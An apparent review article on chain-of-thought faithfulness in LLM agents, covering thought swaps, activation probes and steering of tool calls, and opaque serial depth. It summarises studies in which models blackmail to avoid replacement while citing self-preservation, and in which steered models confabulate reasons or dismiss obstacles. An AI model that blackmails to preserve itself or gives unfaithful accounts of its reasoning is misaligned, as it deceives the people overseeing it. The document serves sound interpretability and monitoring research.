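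In this task, the action depended on the thought, which depended on the history. The model seems to do much of its interpreting while writing the thought, and the action that follows may be little more than a copy of the thought's conclusion.

The researchers' smallest edit supports this reading. They kept the model's own thought but reversed every explicit statement about the file's lock, such as "beta.log is locked". Of Qwen3-8B's 114 thoughts about the locked copy, 107 contained at least one such statement. Across both models and both copies, the edit changed whether the agent moved the file in only one pair, although it made moving the locked file somewhat more likely.

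The edit left the plan unchanged. One edited thought from Qwen3.5-9B lists alpha.log as "unlocked (don't touch)" and concludes that the only unlocked file is the report. The agent then locked the report, as originally planned. The edit also left statements such as "alpha.log and gamma.log are locked" unchanged. The result therefore shows that the command doesn't depend much on the individual statements once the plan is written, but the model may still have relied on those facts when it made the plan.

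The researchers also ran the swap on files that a background job had switched once, so the model had to reverse the starting value. The table again shows how many times the agent moved the file.

| Thought block | Qwen3-8B, locked now | Qwen3-8B, unlocked now | Qwen3.5-9B, locked now | Qwen3.5-9B, unlocked now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 17 | 4 | 98 | 13 |
| Written for this copy | 4 | 37 | 7 | 12 |
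| Written for the other copy | 39 | 4 | 12 | 7 |

There were 122 pairs for Qwen3-8B and 303 for Qwen3.5-9B. Without a thought, both models tended to act on the outdated value. Qwen3-8B corrected this when it wrote a thought, and the swap again reversed its behaviour.

Swapping the thoughts changed little for Qwen3.5-9B. With its own thoughts, it moved the file 7 times in one copy and 12 times in the other, and the swap exactly reversed those counts. Both sets of thoughts mostly led the agent to leave the file alone, so exchanging them could hardly have made much difference, even if the action still followed the thought. The weakness seems to lie in the thoughts themselves. When the researchers asked this model whether a file was locked after an odd number of switches, its answers were close to chance with or without a thought (AUROC 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect).

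### A similar test in a grid world

In a second experiment, on a model from a different developer, the action also usually followed a transplanted thought. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, used gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The agent has to move through a grid drawn in text to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal.

The researchers took the beginning of a thought from one decision and placed it after the prompt for another, in which the agent had chosen a different direction. They then made the model choose immediately. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave an average probability of 60% to 67% to the direction that belonged with the transplanted thought and 13% to 17% to the one that belonged with the prompt, depending on how much of the thought the researchers had transplanted.

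They also added one sentence to the model's unfinished thought, stating that the model's second choice was the correct action. When the model gave its eventual choice a probability below 70%, the sentence always changed the preferred action to the one it named. When that probability was 95% or above, it did so in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred action in only 9.6% of cases. The influence of a thought therefore depends on how firmly the model already prefers an action. In ordinary runs, the preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through the thought.

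### Experiments that found less influence

*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion. Khanzadeh had a GPT-4o agent answer questions in steps, replaced the first step with its logical opposite, and had the agent rewrite the remaining steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then judged how similar the new answer was to the original. If the two were nearly the same, the run counted as a violation, meaning that the answer didn't respond to the changed step. The violation rate was 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics. Khanzadeh calls such reasoning "theater" and argues that the answers come from what the model already knows.

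The sample behind these rates is unclear. The paper describes a set of 500 questions but later refers to an audit of 30 traces, with an overall violation rate of 77%. The three rates can't all come from those 30 traces, because a rate that rounds to 96% needs at least 23 traces and one that rounds to 92% needs at least 12, which already makes 35. The paper doesn't report the number of traces in each category.

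Even if the rates are right, they don't show that the written reasoning had no effect. The model could correct the false step in later steps, and Khanzadeh reports that it often did. In one example, he made the agent start from the premise that humans aren't warming the climate, and its final answer was almost identical to the original. That answer may have depended on the corrected steps. Mouseli and Moayedi replaced the whole thought and asked for a command immediately, so their models couldn't correct it in writing.

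The tasks also differ. GPT-4o can answer many questions about geography or climate from memory, but no model can know from memory whether beta.log is locked in a file system it has never seen. The lower violation rate for mathematics fits this explanation. Project Ariadne also measured changes in final answers rather than tool calls, so its results provide little evidence about whether an agent's actions follow its thoughts.

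The way researchers write a replacement can also hide a thought's influence. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in a scenario where reasoning models sometimes resort to blackmail. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to stop. Sentences they wrote themselves or took from other traces changed the blackmail rate only a little. They then had the model generate many sentences at the same point in its reasoning and kept those with the intended meaning. These sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

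By this standard, artificial contradictions like those in Project Ariadne probably understate how much reasoning influences the action. The swapped thoughts in the file-lock experiment would have seemed less out of place, because the same model wrote them about an almost identical history. Inserting a foreign sentence is also a weaker test than replacing a whole thought, because the model can ignore one sentence and continue with the rest.

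*Evaluating the Causal Effect of Chain-of-Thought on Groundedness in Tool-Use Agents*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, tests whether an agent's visible reasoning makes it more likely that the evidence supports the final answer. It compares answers given with the original reasoning, with an edited version and with none, while the evidence stays the same. This is a useful test of groundedness, but because the evidence is already fixed, it can't show whether a thought led the agent to make a particular tool call.

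### Why influence doesn't make a thought truthful

In the swap, the agent acted on a thought that described the wrong history, so the thought strongly influenced the action even though it was false about the file. The experiment shows that the model uses the text in front of it, but not that the model's own thoughts reveal everything that shaped them.

Macar and colleagues show how a thought can pass on an influence without mentioning it. They gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions, each with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as that a professor favoured B. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, one trace in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, pasted in the trace up to a given sentence, and had the model continue from there 100 times.

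The model gave the hinted answer more often as more of the trace was pasted in, although the hint had been removed. The effect usually built up gradually, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. The hint seems to have affected many small decisions, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in reasoning written with a hint. A swap test would correctly show that these thoughts influenced the answer, but a person reading them would not learn about the professor in the hint.

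A thought can also state a reason that has hardly any influence on the action. In the blackmail scenario, models sometimes wrote sentences like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Macar and colleagues removed these sentences and resampled the rest of the reasoning until the idea no longer came up, and the models' decisions hardly changed. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect on the decision. These results suggest that self-preservation, though stated as a motive, had little to do with the decision, so a reader who took the reasoning at face value could misjudge why the model acted.

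The file-lock experiments don't include a hidden influence of this kind. The researchers could test faithfulness by adding an irrelevant line that makes the agent favour one file, then checking whether its thoughts mention that line. The swap supports the narrower conclusion that if a thought contains a plan to move a locked file, the agent is likely to carry it out. A person or program that read the thought first might therefore be able to prevent the violation, but Mouseli and Moayedi didn't test such a monitor.

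### From file locks to larger agents

In the file-lock task, thoughts lowered the violation rate for all five sizes of Qwen3 that Mouseli and Moayedi tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The reduction was about 20 points for the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models and 11.5 points for the largest. Larger models made fewer mistakes without thoughts, so the gap may continue to shrink as models grow. The researchers didn't test a model close in size to the leading commercial ones.

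The task also favours written thoughts more than much agent work does. Each action is a short command that the model can write out in its plan and then repeat. A coding agent's thought may describe a hundred lines of code in one sentence, which leaves the model much more to decide while writing the action. The full history also stayed in the prompt. If the scaffold had shortened it, a retained thought could have been the only record of a fact.

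For the same model, the benefit of written thoughts varies from task to task. In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B with and without thoughts before any further training. Thoughts raised its success rate from 33% to 50% in the household game but lowered it from 18% to 16% on the mock shopping site. In a text game about science experiments, they raised its average score only from 17 to 19 out of 100. The large effect in the file-lock task therefore can't be a general property of the model.

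The evidence that an action follows its thought is stronger than the evidence that thoughts always help. The swap worked on two Qwen models, and the grid-world experiment found a similar effect in an OpenAI model. But all three models are small, and both tasks have simple rules and only a few commands. The experiments show that thoughts can determine what an agent does, but not how often they do so in everyday use.

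## Whether the choice of tool is fixed before any thought is written

The swapped thoughts in the file-lock task show that an action can depend on the text just before it, but not when a model chooses its action in an ordinary run. The model might be pre-committed, meaning that its choice is already fixed once it has read the prompt and would be the same whatever it wrote next.

The trace alone can't show whether the model made its choice before writing, so Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for evidence in the model's internal activity. They conclude that reasoning models can encode the choice to call a tool before they write anything. Their measurements support the weaker claim that the choice is often predictable at that point.

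### How probes and steering work

A language model turns each token of its input into a list of numbers, called an activation, and revises the list in a series of layers. The model predicts the first word of its reply from the activation at the last token of the prompt. At that point it has processed the whole request but written nothing.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads one piece of information from an activation. To train one for tool calls, researchers save activations from many runs and label each run y = 1 if the agent called a tool and y = 0 if it didn't. They then fit a weight for every number in the list. For an activation x, the probe's estimate of the probability of a call is

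ŷ = σ(w · x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The product w · x is a weighted sum, and σ turns it into a value between 0 and 1. The probe predicts a tool call if that value is 0.5 or above. For example, a sum of 2 gives 0.88, so the probe predicts a call. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of −[y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)], which penalises confident mistakes most heavily.

Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen run with a tool call gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen run without one. An AUROC of 0.95 does not mean that the probe is right 95% of the time.

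A good probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. Steering can test this. Researchers average the activations from runs with a tool call (μ₊) and from runs without one (μ₋), and add the difference to the activation h in a new run:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

h′ = h + αv

Esakkiraja and colleagues push the model towards a tool call with a positive α, which they call injection, or away from one with a negative α, which they call suppression.

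### Reading the decision at the end of the prompt

Esakkiraja and colleagues ran both methods on two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They studied only whether the agent called a tool, not which tool it called.

Most of their examples come from When2Call, a benchmark from NVIDIA. Each example has a user's request, a list of tools that may be empty, and a label for the right response. In about 57% of the examples, the agent should call a tool. In the others, it should say that the tools can't help (17%), ask for missing information (14%) or answer directly (12%). The researchers treated these three responses as "no tool". They built a second test from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) by combining its simple tool requests with requests that none of the listed tools can handle.

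The researchers trained separate probes on several layers at nine positions, from the end of the prompt to the first token after the thoughts. Before the first thought, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. The AUROC dropped at a point about 5% of the way through the thoughts, then rose to almost 1.0 by the end. The prediction made before the first thought agreed with the one made at the end of the thoughts in more than 80% of runs, and the later prediction almost always matched what the agent did. In gpt-oss-20b, the early probes also did well but agreed less often with the late ones.

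The early and late predictions agreed in just over 80% of runs and differed in just under a fifth. When they differed, either the probe was wrong or the model changed its choice while writing, and the agreement rate doesn't show which.

Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the dip reflects uncertainty that thinking introduces, but it could also come from differences in what the runs are writing. At the end of the prompt, every run is at the same place in the chat format. Five per cent of the way into the thoughts, one run may be halfway through restating the request while another is naming a tool, and the activations also have to carry whatever the model needs to produce the next word. These differences could make the decision harder for the probe to detect. The model can still draw on the activations at the end of the prompt, so a weaker probe result at a later token doesn't show that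 the model has lost the information.

### Changing the decision by steering

The researchers then tried to reverse the decision in 100 new examples for each model, benchmark and direction. The table shows the percentage of decisions that flipped at the highest steering strength. GLM-Z1-9B had no setting without thoughts.

| Model and benchmark | α | Call suppressed, with thoughts | Call suppressed, no thoughts | Call injected, with thoughts | Call injected, no thoughts |
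|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 12 | 49 | 18 | 62 | 29 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 12 | 26 | 20 | 53 | 27 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 12 | 11 | – | 21 | – |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 30 | 58 | – | 79 | – |

(The paper's summary gives the range as 7% to 79%, but at lower strengths its own table goes down to 2%. Another table counts 45 flips where this one has 49.)

A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so the direction itself influences tool calls and the flips weren't just the result of disturbing the model. But most decisions stayed the same in six of the eight tests of Qwen3-4B and in both tests of GLM-Z1-9B on When2Call, where tripling the strength raised the suppression rate only from 10% to 11%.

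Steering mostly changed decisions that had followed longer thoughts. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the tool calls that steering suppressed had originally followed 537 tokens of thought on average, compared with 208 for those that remained. For injection, the averages were 420 tokens for changed decisions and 158 for unchanged ones. The difference was in the same direction in all eight such comparisons, although in one it was tiny. If longer thoughts are a sign of doubt, steering worked best when the model was unsure, which is when it is least likely to have committed to a decision in advance. Similarly, in the grid-world experiment, an inserted sentence had less effect when the model already strongly preferred an action.

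### Baby Shark at full volume

The steered models often wrote reasons for the decision the researchers had pushed them towards. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark" when its only tool was set_volume. The probe's estimated probability of a tool call was 0.16. Without steering, the model wrote that the tool couldn't play music and told the user so.

With steering, the model again wrote that the tool adjusts the volume and that the user wants music. It then wrote that the user might want to play the song and that "the function is set_volume". It concluded that the right action was to set the volume to 100, and the agent made that call.

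Two other models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified each steered response into one of six categories by how it differed from the original. The counts below combine both steered models and both benchmarks, and include only the flipped decisions on which the judges agreed.

| Category | The steered response | Flips towards a call | Flips away from a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulated support | Invents facts, default values or wishes of the user | 108 | 4 |
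| Constraint override | Notes an obstacle and dismisses it for a weak reason | 48 | 0 |
| Inflated deliberation | Hedges and reconsiders much more | 0 | 29 |
| Decision instability | Argues for one action and then shifts | 4 | 32 |
| Seamless divergence | Argues fluently for the other action | 1 | 23 |
| No meaningful difference | Differs only on the surface | 0 | 0 |

In 156 of the 161 flips towards a tool call, the model invented support or dismissed an obstacle. Esakkiraja and colleagues take this as evidence that written reasoning often rationalises a decision, and warn against trusting that reasoning as an explanation.

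The difference between the two columns suggests that the pattern depends partly on the task. Injection started from requests for which the model had made no call, often because no tool fitted or some information was missing. To call a tool anyway, the model has to make up arguments for it, whereas under suppression it only has to find a reason to doubt the call. Asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen3-4B originally filled in the city and called the search tool. Under suppression, it wrote nearly three times as much, questioned whether the city needed a state after it, and asked the user for more details.

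The judges also knew which response the researchers had steered and in which direction, and this may have influenced their labels. They agreed on between 62% and 93% of pairs. The paper compares this with a chance rate of 1 in 36, but two judges who picked from six categories at random would agree one time in six. The judges' agreement is still far above that rate.

A rationalisation can also be causal. The thought about Baby Shark is a poor argument, but the volume of 100 appears in the thought before it appears in the call, and the agent might not have made the call without it. The thought isn't faithful, because it omits the real cause, the added vector. Faithfulness is a harsh standard here, though, because the model could not have learned about the vector from the prompt.

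### Why a flip doesn't date the decision

Esakkiraja and colleagues calculated the steering vector from activations at the end of the prompt, but added it both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote its thoughts and reply. The vector could therefore have led to the same tool call in two ways. It could have settled the decision before the first thought, or it could have shifted each sentence slightly towards calling a tool, until the thoughts contained reasons for the call.

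The runs without thoughts are evidence against the simplest version of pre-commitment. For Qwen3-4B, thoughts roughly doubled or tripled the flip rate in three of the four comparisons, by margins too large to be chance. The difference in the fourth, 26% against 20%, could be chance. If the decision had been fixed beforehand and the thoughts only rationalized it, writing them shouldn't have made it easier to change. The thoughts may have carried the vector's effect to the decision, as the swapped thoughts did. Longer outputs may instead have given the vector more tokens to act on, but this also implies that the decision was still open while the model was writing.

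The size of the push is another problem. Taken literally, the formula makes α = 12 a push of twelve times the average difference between runs with and without a call. The researchers may have first scaled the vector to a standard length, though the paper doesn't mention doing so. That would explain why GLM-Z1-9B needed a larger α on BFCL, where its activations were larger. A large push can also do more than shift the quantity a probe measures. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026), adding a vector raised Qwen3-4B's rate of tool calls to 82%, while setting the activation to a chosen position along the same direction raised it by less.

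Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, tested Qwen3-8B with its thoughts turned off, so that the first token of the reply either opened a tool call or began an ordinary answer. They wrote 500 pairs of coding requests that differed only in the verb. The model called a tool when asked to "write" a function and answered in text when asked to "discuss" the same function. The researchers averaged the difference between the model's activations on the two requests over 300 pairs. They then steered the model by adding this average in one layer, only at the last token of the prompt. On the other 200 pairs, adding it raised the rate of tool calls on "discuss" requests from 0 to 100%, and subtracting it lowered the rate on "write" requests from 100% to 0.

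The vector also worked, though less reliably, in long conversations from a telecoms benchmark with 16 to 43 tools. It suppressed 36.7% of calls and produced a call on 70.0% of turns that would otherwise have been text. A random vector of the same size suppressed 1.5% of calls and produced none.

This experiment shows when the model chooses a tool, but only for a model that writes no thoughts. That model's next token is its choice, so the choice must be made by then. The experiment doesn't test whether a few hundred tokens of reasoning could have changed it.

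Gong and colleagues also removed parts of the prompt to find out which ones make the model more likely to call a tool. The table gives the average probability of a call.

| Prompt contains | Neutral request | Request to discuss or analyse |
|---|---|---|
| Role instructions, tool schemas and call format | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| The same without the call format | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| The same without the tool schemas | 0.95 | 0.41 |
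| Only the call format | 1.00 | 0.995 |

The instructions for how to write a call were enough alone to make the model call a tool for nearly any coding request, even one that asked only for discussion. That is close to template-following, because the form of the prompt set the action and the goal hardly mattered. With the full prompt, the model's choice depended heavily on the goal. The researchers found that, inside the model, requests to discuss mainly suppressed the tendency to call, while requests to write left it in place. So the model seems to start from a default set by the format and override it when the request calls for something else.

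### What else a probe could be reading

Even a perfect score from a probe at the end of the prompt might come from features of the request that make the decision easy to guess. Some When2Call examples list no tools, so anyone could predict from the prompt that the agent won't call one. In the BFCL test, the requests that suit a tool and those that don't come from different collections, so a probe could succeed partly by telling the collections apart. A classifier trained only on the words of the prompt would show how much of the score comes from such clues, but Esakkiraja and colleagues don't report one.

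The probe could also be detecting how hard the request is. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would fail a task without a tool, regardless of what the agent then did. The tasks ranged from sums like 235 × 48 to arithmetic with numbers in the trillions, and from the capital of France to questions about invented events. The probes had an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models at the last token of the prompt, about the same as the probes that predict the agent's decision.

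The models often didn't act on this information. On 750 easy tasks, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls. A probe can therefore do very well by detecting a fact about the task that doesn't determine what the model does.

Some evidence suggests that a decision signal exists alongside the difficulty signal. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained one set of probes on whether a model needed a tool and another on whether it called one. In the late layers, at the last token of the prompt, the weights of the two probes were almost perpendicular, so the probes detected different things. Esakkiraja and colleagues trained their probes on calls, so those probes may also have detected more than difficulty.

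The activations at the end of the prompt also respond to which tools are available. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), the researchers deleted the tool that a request called for, and the model often named another from the list. They tried to predict the replacement twice, once from the activations before the deletion and once from those after it. In 21 cases, only one of the two predictions was right, and in 18 of those it was the one based on the later activations. This suggests that the model had begun to match the request to the available tools before it wrote anything. The match was loose, however, as the better prediction for Qwen3-4B was right in only five or six cases out of ten.

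A single sentence can override the model's inclination at the end of the prompt. Sun and colleagues used their probe to choose the opening of the model's reply, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool", and the model continued from there. This cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%. The models would have made many of the calls this removed, so the prompt alone can't have fixed the decision to use a tool.

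Whether the probe detects a decision or an easy request matters for training. Esakkiraja and colleagues propose penalising a model when the probe is already confident before the thoughts begin, hoping that the model's reasoning will then determine its actions. If the probe is confident because the request is easy, the model would be penalised for recognising that.

### A decision that appeared at the end of the thoughts

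Mendi and Bent (2026) ran a similar test in *Why2Speak* with the missing baseline and got a very different result. In their task, Qwen3-8B reads part of a group conversation and decides whether an assistant should speak up, for example to correct a factual error, or stay silent. Like deciding whether to call a tool, this is a choice between acting and not acting.

Mendi and Bent compared examples within the same type of situation, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising where an example came from. They also trained a classifier on the words of the prompt alone.

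| What the classifier reads | AUROC for the model's decision |
|---|---|
| Words of the prompt | 0.631 |
| Activations before the thoughts | 0.664 |
| Activations 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| Activations at the end of the thoughts | 0.976 |

For at least three quarters of the thoughts, the activations predicted the decision hardly better than the words of the prompt did. The method can detect an early decision. When Mendi and Bent trained the same model to decide without writing thoughts, a probe at the end of the prompt had an AUROC of 0.997.

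Before the first thought, the activations contained more information about the situation than about the decision. A probe could tell which of five kinds of contribution the conversation called for, such as a correction or a definition, with a balanced accuracy of 0.51, compared with 0.20 for guessing and 0.29 for a probe trained on shuffled labels. By the end of the thoughts, accuracy had fallen from 0.51 to 0.34. The model seems to have classified the situation first and chosen what to do only later.

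The late rise may also occur because, by the end of its thoughts, the model has already written that it should stay silent, and the probe is detecting that sentence. The result comes from only 196 examples and four positions within the thoughts. When Mendi and Bent used complete conversations instead of shortened ones, they found a modest early signal that the words of the prompt didn't explain, so they don't claim that the decision always forms late.

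They also tested whether the thoughts mattered by cutting them off halfway, which changed 27.7% of decisions. Replacing the full thoughts with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Most of the effect of the cuts may therefore come from disrupting the usual format, but the first half of the real thoughts preserved more decisions than the filler did, so their content had some influence.

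The two tasks may differ in how much thinking they need. Without thoughts, Qwen3-8B almost always chose to speak, including in 98.9% of the cases where it should have stayed silent, so it had no usable decision to commit to in advance. Choosing a tool takes much less thought when the request is for the weather in a named place and the list includes a weather tool.

### The next word and the final answer

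A probe inside the thoughts can also appear to detect the decision when it is only detecting the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles in which a model considers several candidates in writing before it names one as the answer. They took the activation just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, when it hadn't yet named the right one. On these activations, they trained one probe to predict the candidate about to appear and another to predict the final answer.

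For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time, against 23.4% for guessing. The second was right 22.1% of the time, against 18.6%. Results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar. Probes could read the final answer only just before the model wrote it. In Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the answer appeared in the conclusion, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before. A researcher who probed only the last position might conclude that the model had decided, even though the probe was only detecting the next word.

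The same paper also reports the opposite result. Qwen3-8B, with thoughts turned on, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A probe for the model's final answer beat the baseline by 63 points, compared with 23 for a probe for the next option the model would mention. The final answer could be decoded even before the model had mentioned any option, which fits other reports of early commitment in question answering. The model, questions, type of probe and positions all differed from the first experiment, so Han and colleagues can't tell which difference reversed the result.

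For tool calls, this problem mainly affects readings taken during or after the thoughts. We would expect an AUROC close to 1.0 just before a call whether the model decided early or late. The reading at the end of the prompt is less affected, because the model usually restates the request next instead of naming a tool.

### Telling prediction from pre-commitment

A simple first test is to run the same request many times. The prompt is the same in every run, so the activations at the end of it are too, and only the thoughts vary. If the agent calls a tool in 30 runs out of 50, its state before the first thought can't have fixed the decision. Esakkiraja and colleagues don't report how often decisions varied across runs of the same request.

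*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) applies a version of this test to refusals of harmful requests. The researchers kept the first part of a model's thoughts and had the model write the rest several times. When they kept at least the first 20%, the outcome hardly varied. They take this as evidence that much of the later reasoning is rationalisation, but they also warn that some requests are so clear that the right decision is obvious from the start.

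A decision that never varies could still depend on the thoughts, since a person who adds up a bill correctly every time hasn't decided the total in advance. To separate the two possibilities, researchers would have to change the model's state before the thoughts and the thoughts themselves independently. The experiment could go like this:

1. Choose requests on which the agent sometimes calls a tool and sometimes doesn't, with tool lists that don't give the decision away.
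2. Run each request normally and save the thought.
3. Run it again with a steering vector added only at the last token of the prompt, and save that thought too.
4. Place each saved thought after each version of the prompt, and make the model act at once.

| | Thought from the normal run | Thought from the steered run |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt not steered | The ordinary decision | A flip means that the thought carried the effect |
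| Prompt steered | A flip means that the effect bypassed the thought | The full effect of steering |

The decision should follow the rows, regardless of column, if the model has chosen a tool before writing, and the columns if it decides by writing. A random vector of the same size would show how much any disturbance of that size changes the decision. Neither existing experiment provides the results for this table, because Gong and colleagues steered at the right position but without thoughts, while Esakkiraja and colleagues allowed thoughts but steered throughout.

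*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) describes a way to estimate when a model makes a decision without steering it. The researchers split a thought into sentences, cut it off after each one, and ask the model for its verdict, recording the probability of every option. If this were applied to tool calls, a probability that stayed flat from the first sentence would suggest an early decision, and one that moved would show roughly when the model settled. But asking early may produce a decision the model wouldn't otherwise have made. In the conversation task, Qwen3-8B would nearly always choose to speak if it were cut off before its first sentence, which is better evidence of how it behaves without thoughts than of what it had decided.

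## Which tasks need written steps

The amount of computation a choice takes partly determines whether a model can make it before writing. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before producing its next token, and some choices depend on a long chain of intermediate results. Writing those results down is a way around the limit.

### How writing adds computation

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass every token through the same fixed number of layers. Each layer can use information about all the earlier tokens, but only what the layers below it have computed. A late layer's results can reach an early layer only through the output. Once the model has written a token, the software adds it to the input, where the first layer can use it.

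Suppose a lamp is off and a list records eight moments, with 1 for a press of its switch and 0 for no press: 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. Whether the lamp ends up on depends on the parity of the presses, meaning whether their number is odd or even. If sₜ is the lamp's state after entry xₜ, then

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ ⊕ xₜ

where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A model that writes the state after each entry produces "on, on, off, on, on, off, on, on". Every word requires only the word before it and one new entry, so a list of 8,000 entries is longer but no harder at any step.

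A model that has to answer at once must do all this within its layers. If each layer handled one entry, a 30-layer model could process only 30 entries. Combining neighbouring entries in pairs is faster. In three rounds, the eight entries become 1, 0, 1, 1, then 1, 0, and finally 1, which means the lamp is on. For n entries this takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up, so 8,000 entries take 13.

So parity doesn't need written steps if the model has learned a method like this one. Qwen3.5-9B handled odd numbers of switches badly in the file-lock task. A shortage of layers can't have been the reason, because an eight-turn run had at most three switches.

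Other problems probably have no such shortcut. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, give the example of planning a series of actions whose outcomes are partly random. If some widely believed mathematical conjectures hold, no method can do this kind of planning in a number of rounds that grows only logarithmically with the problem's size.

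Tokens with no meaning can also add computation. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2024 paper from New York University in which strings of dots worked in place of readable reasoning. Each dot gives the model another position at which to compute, but the dot is the same whatever the model has worked out, so it can't carry a result back to the first layer. Dots should therefore help with problems that split into many independent parts, but not with long chains of dependent steps. They made no clear difference in the file-lock task.

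An agent can also get a result into its prompt by acting, as the file-lock agent did when it ran "stat" instead of working out the lock from the history.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, wanted to measure how much a model can work out between one readable token and the next. They treat the model as a circuit of simple operations. Each operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, or applies a function to one. The depth of a circuit is the number of operations on its longest path from input to output. Many circuits can compute the same function f, so they take the shallowest:

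Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (max over paths P in C of the length of P)

The analysis covers only circuits whose size is polynomial in the number of the model's parameters, because otherwise a gigantic lookup table could replace any computation.

Next, someone has to decide which points in the circuit a person can interpret. For an ordinary language model, these are the tokens. If f^u is the function that computes an interpretable point u from earlier interpretable points, then

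opaque serial depth = max over u of Depth(f^u)

This is the longest chain of dependent operations that the model can run without producing something readable.

The paper works through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. The first layer multiplies and then applies a function, which makes 2 operations in a row. The second multiplies, adds four numbers in two rounds of pairs and applies a function, which makes 4. The output layer multiplies and adds, for another 3, so the depth is at most 9. The same kind of count for Google's Gemma 3 models gives these upper bounds:

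| Model | Bound for T tokens | Bound at maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to the bound for the largest model, so a longer prompt gives the model almost no extra depth for its next token. But each token the model writes allows another chain of up to about the same length.

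These numbers are upper bounds, and the true depth may be much lower, because the researchers counted the operations in one circuit and can't search all the others. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication, so a depth of 11,662 doesn't mean 11,662 steps of reasoning, and nobody knows how many presses of the lamp's switch it would cover. The measure also assumes that the tokens are interpretable, which the calculation doesn't establish.

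The measure is more useful for comparing designs. If a model passed its activations from one step to the next instead of writing tokens, the bound would grow in proportion to the number of unwritten steps. If it kept a lasting memory of activations, the model's size and the length of its text would no longer set a bound. Storing an agent's memory as readable text does not change the depth.

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applies the measure to a Google model that drafts a whole passage and refines it in rounds. It concludes that the model keeps most of the transparency of ordinary written reasoning, but warns that heavy training on outcomes alone could make such models more opaque. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a variant of the measure to complement tests of what models can do without written thoughts. These tests are necessary because an upper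 limit doesn't show how much a particular model can do.

### Recall questions and multi-step questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared easy and hard multiple-choice questions on two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The easy questions came from MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and the hard ones from GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions that need several steps.

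The researchers tried three ways of predicting the model's final answer from successive portions of its thoughts. They applied a probe to the model's activations. They also used forced answering, in which they cut the thoughts off and had the model answer immediately. Finally, they used a second language model as a monitor, to identify from the text so far which answer, if any, the first model had settled on.

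On MMLU, the probe and forced answering did well from the beginning, while the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved more gradually. When the accuracy of the probe and the monitor rose at similar rates, the answer became apparent in the text about as fast as it formed in the model. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between these rates was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so that model's text lagged behind even on hard questions.

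Boppana and colleagues call the early text on easy questions performative. On one question about the phrase "New World Order", the probe predicted an answer with over 90% confidence before the first thought. DeepSeek-R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. But the monitor was told not to name an answer until the text supported one, so the gap between the probe and the monitor mainly shows that the model doesn't state its answer early. A person who is fairly sure of an answer may also check the other options before giving it.

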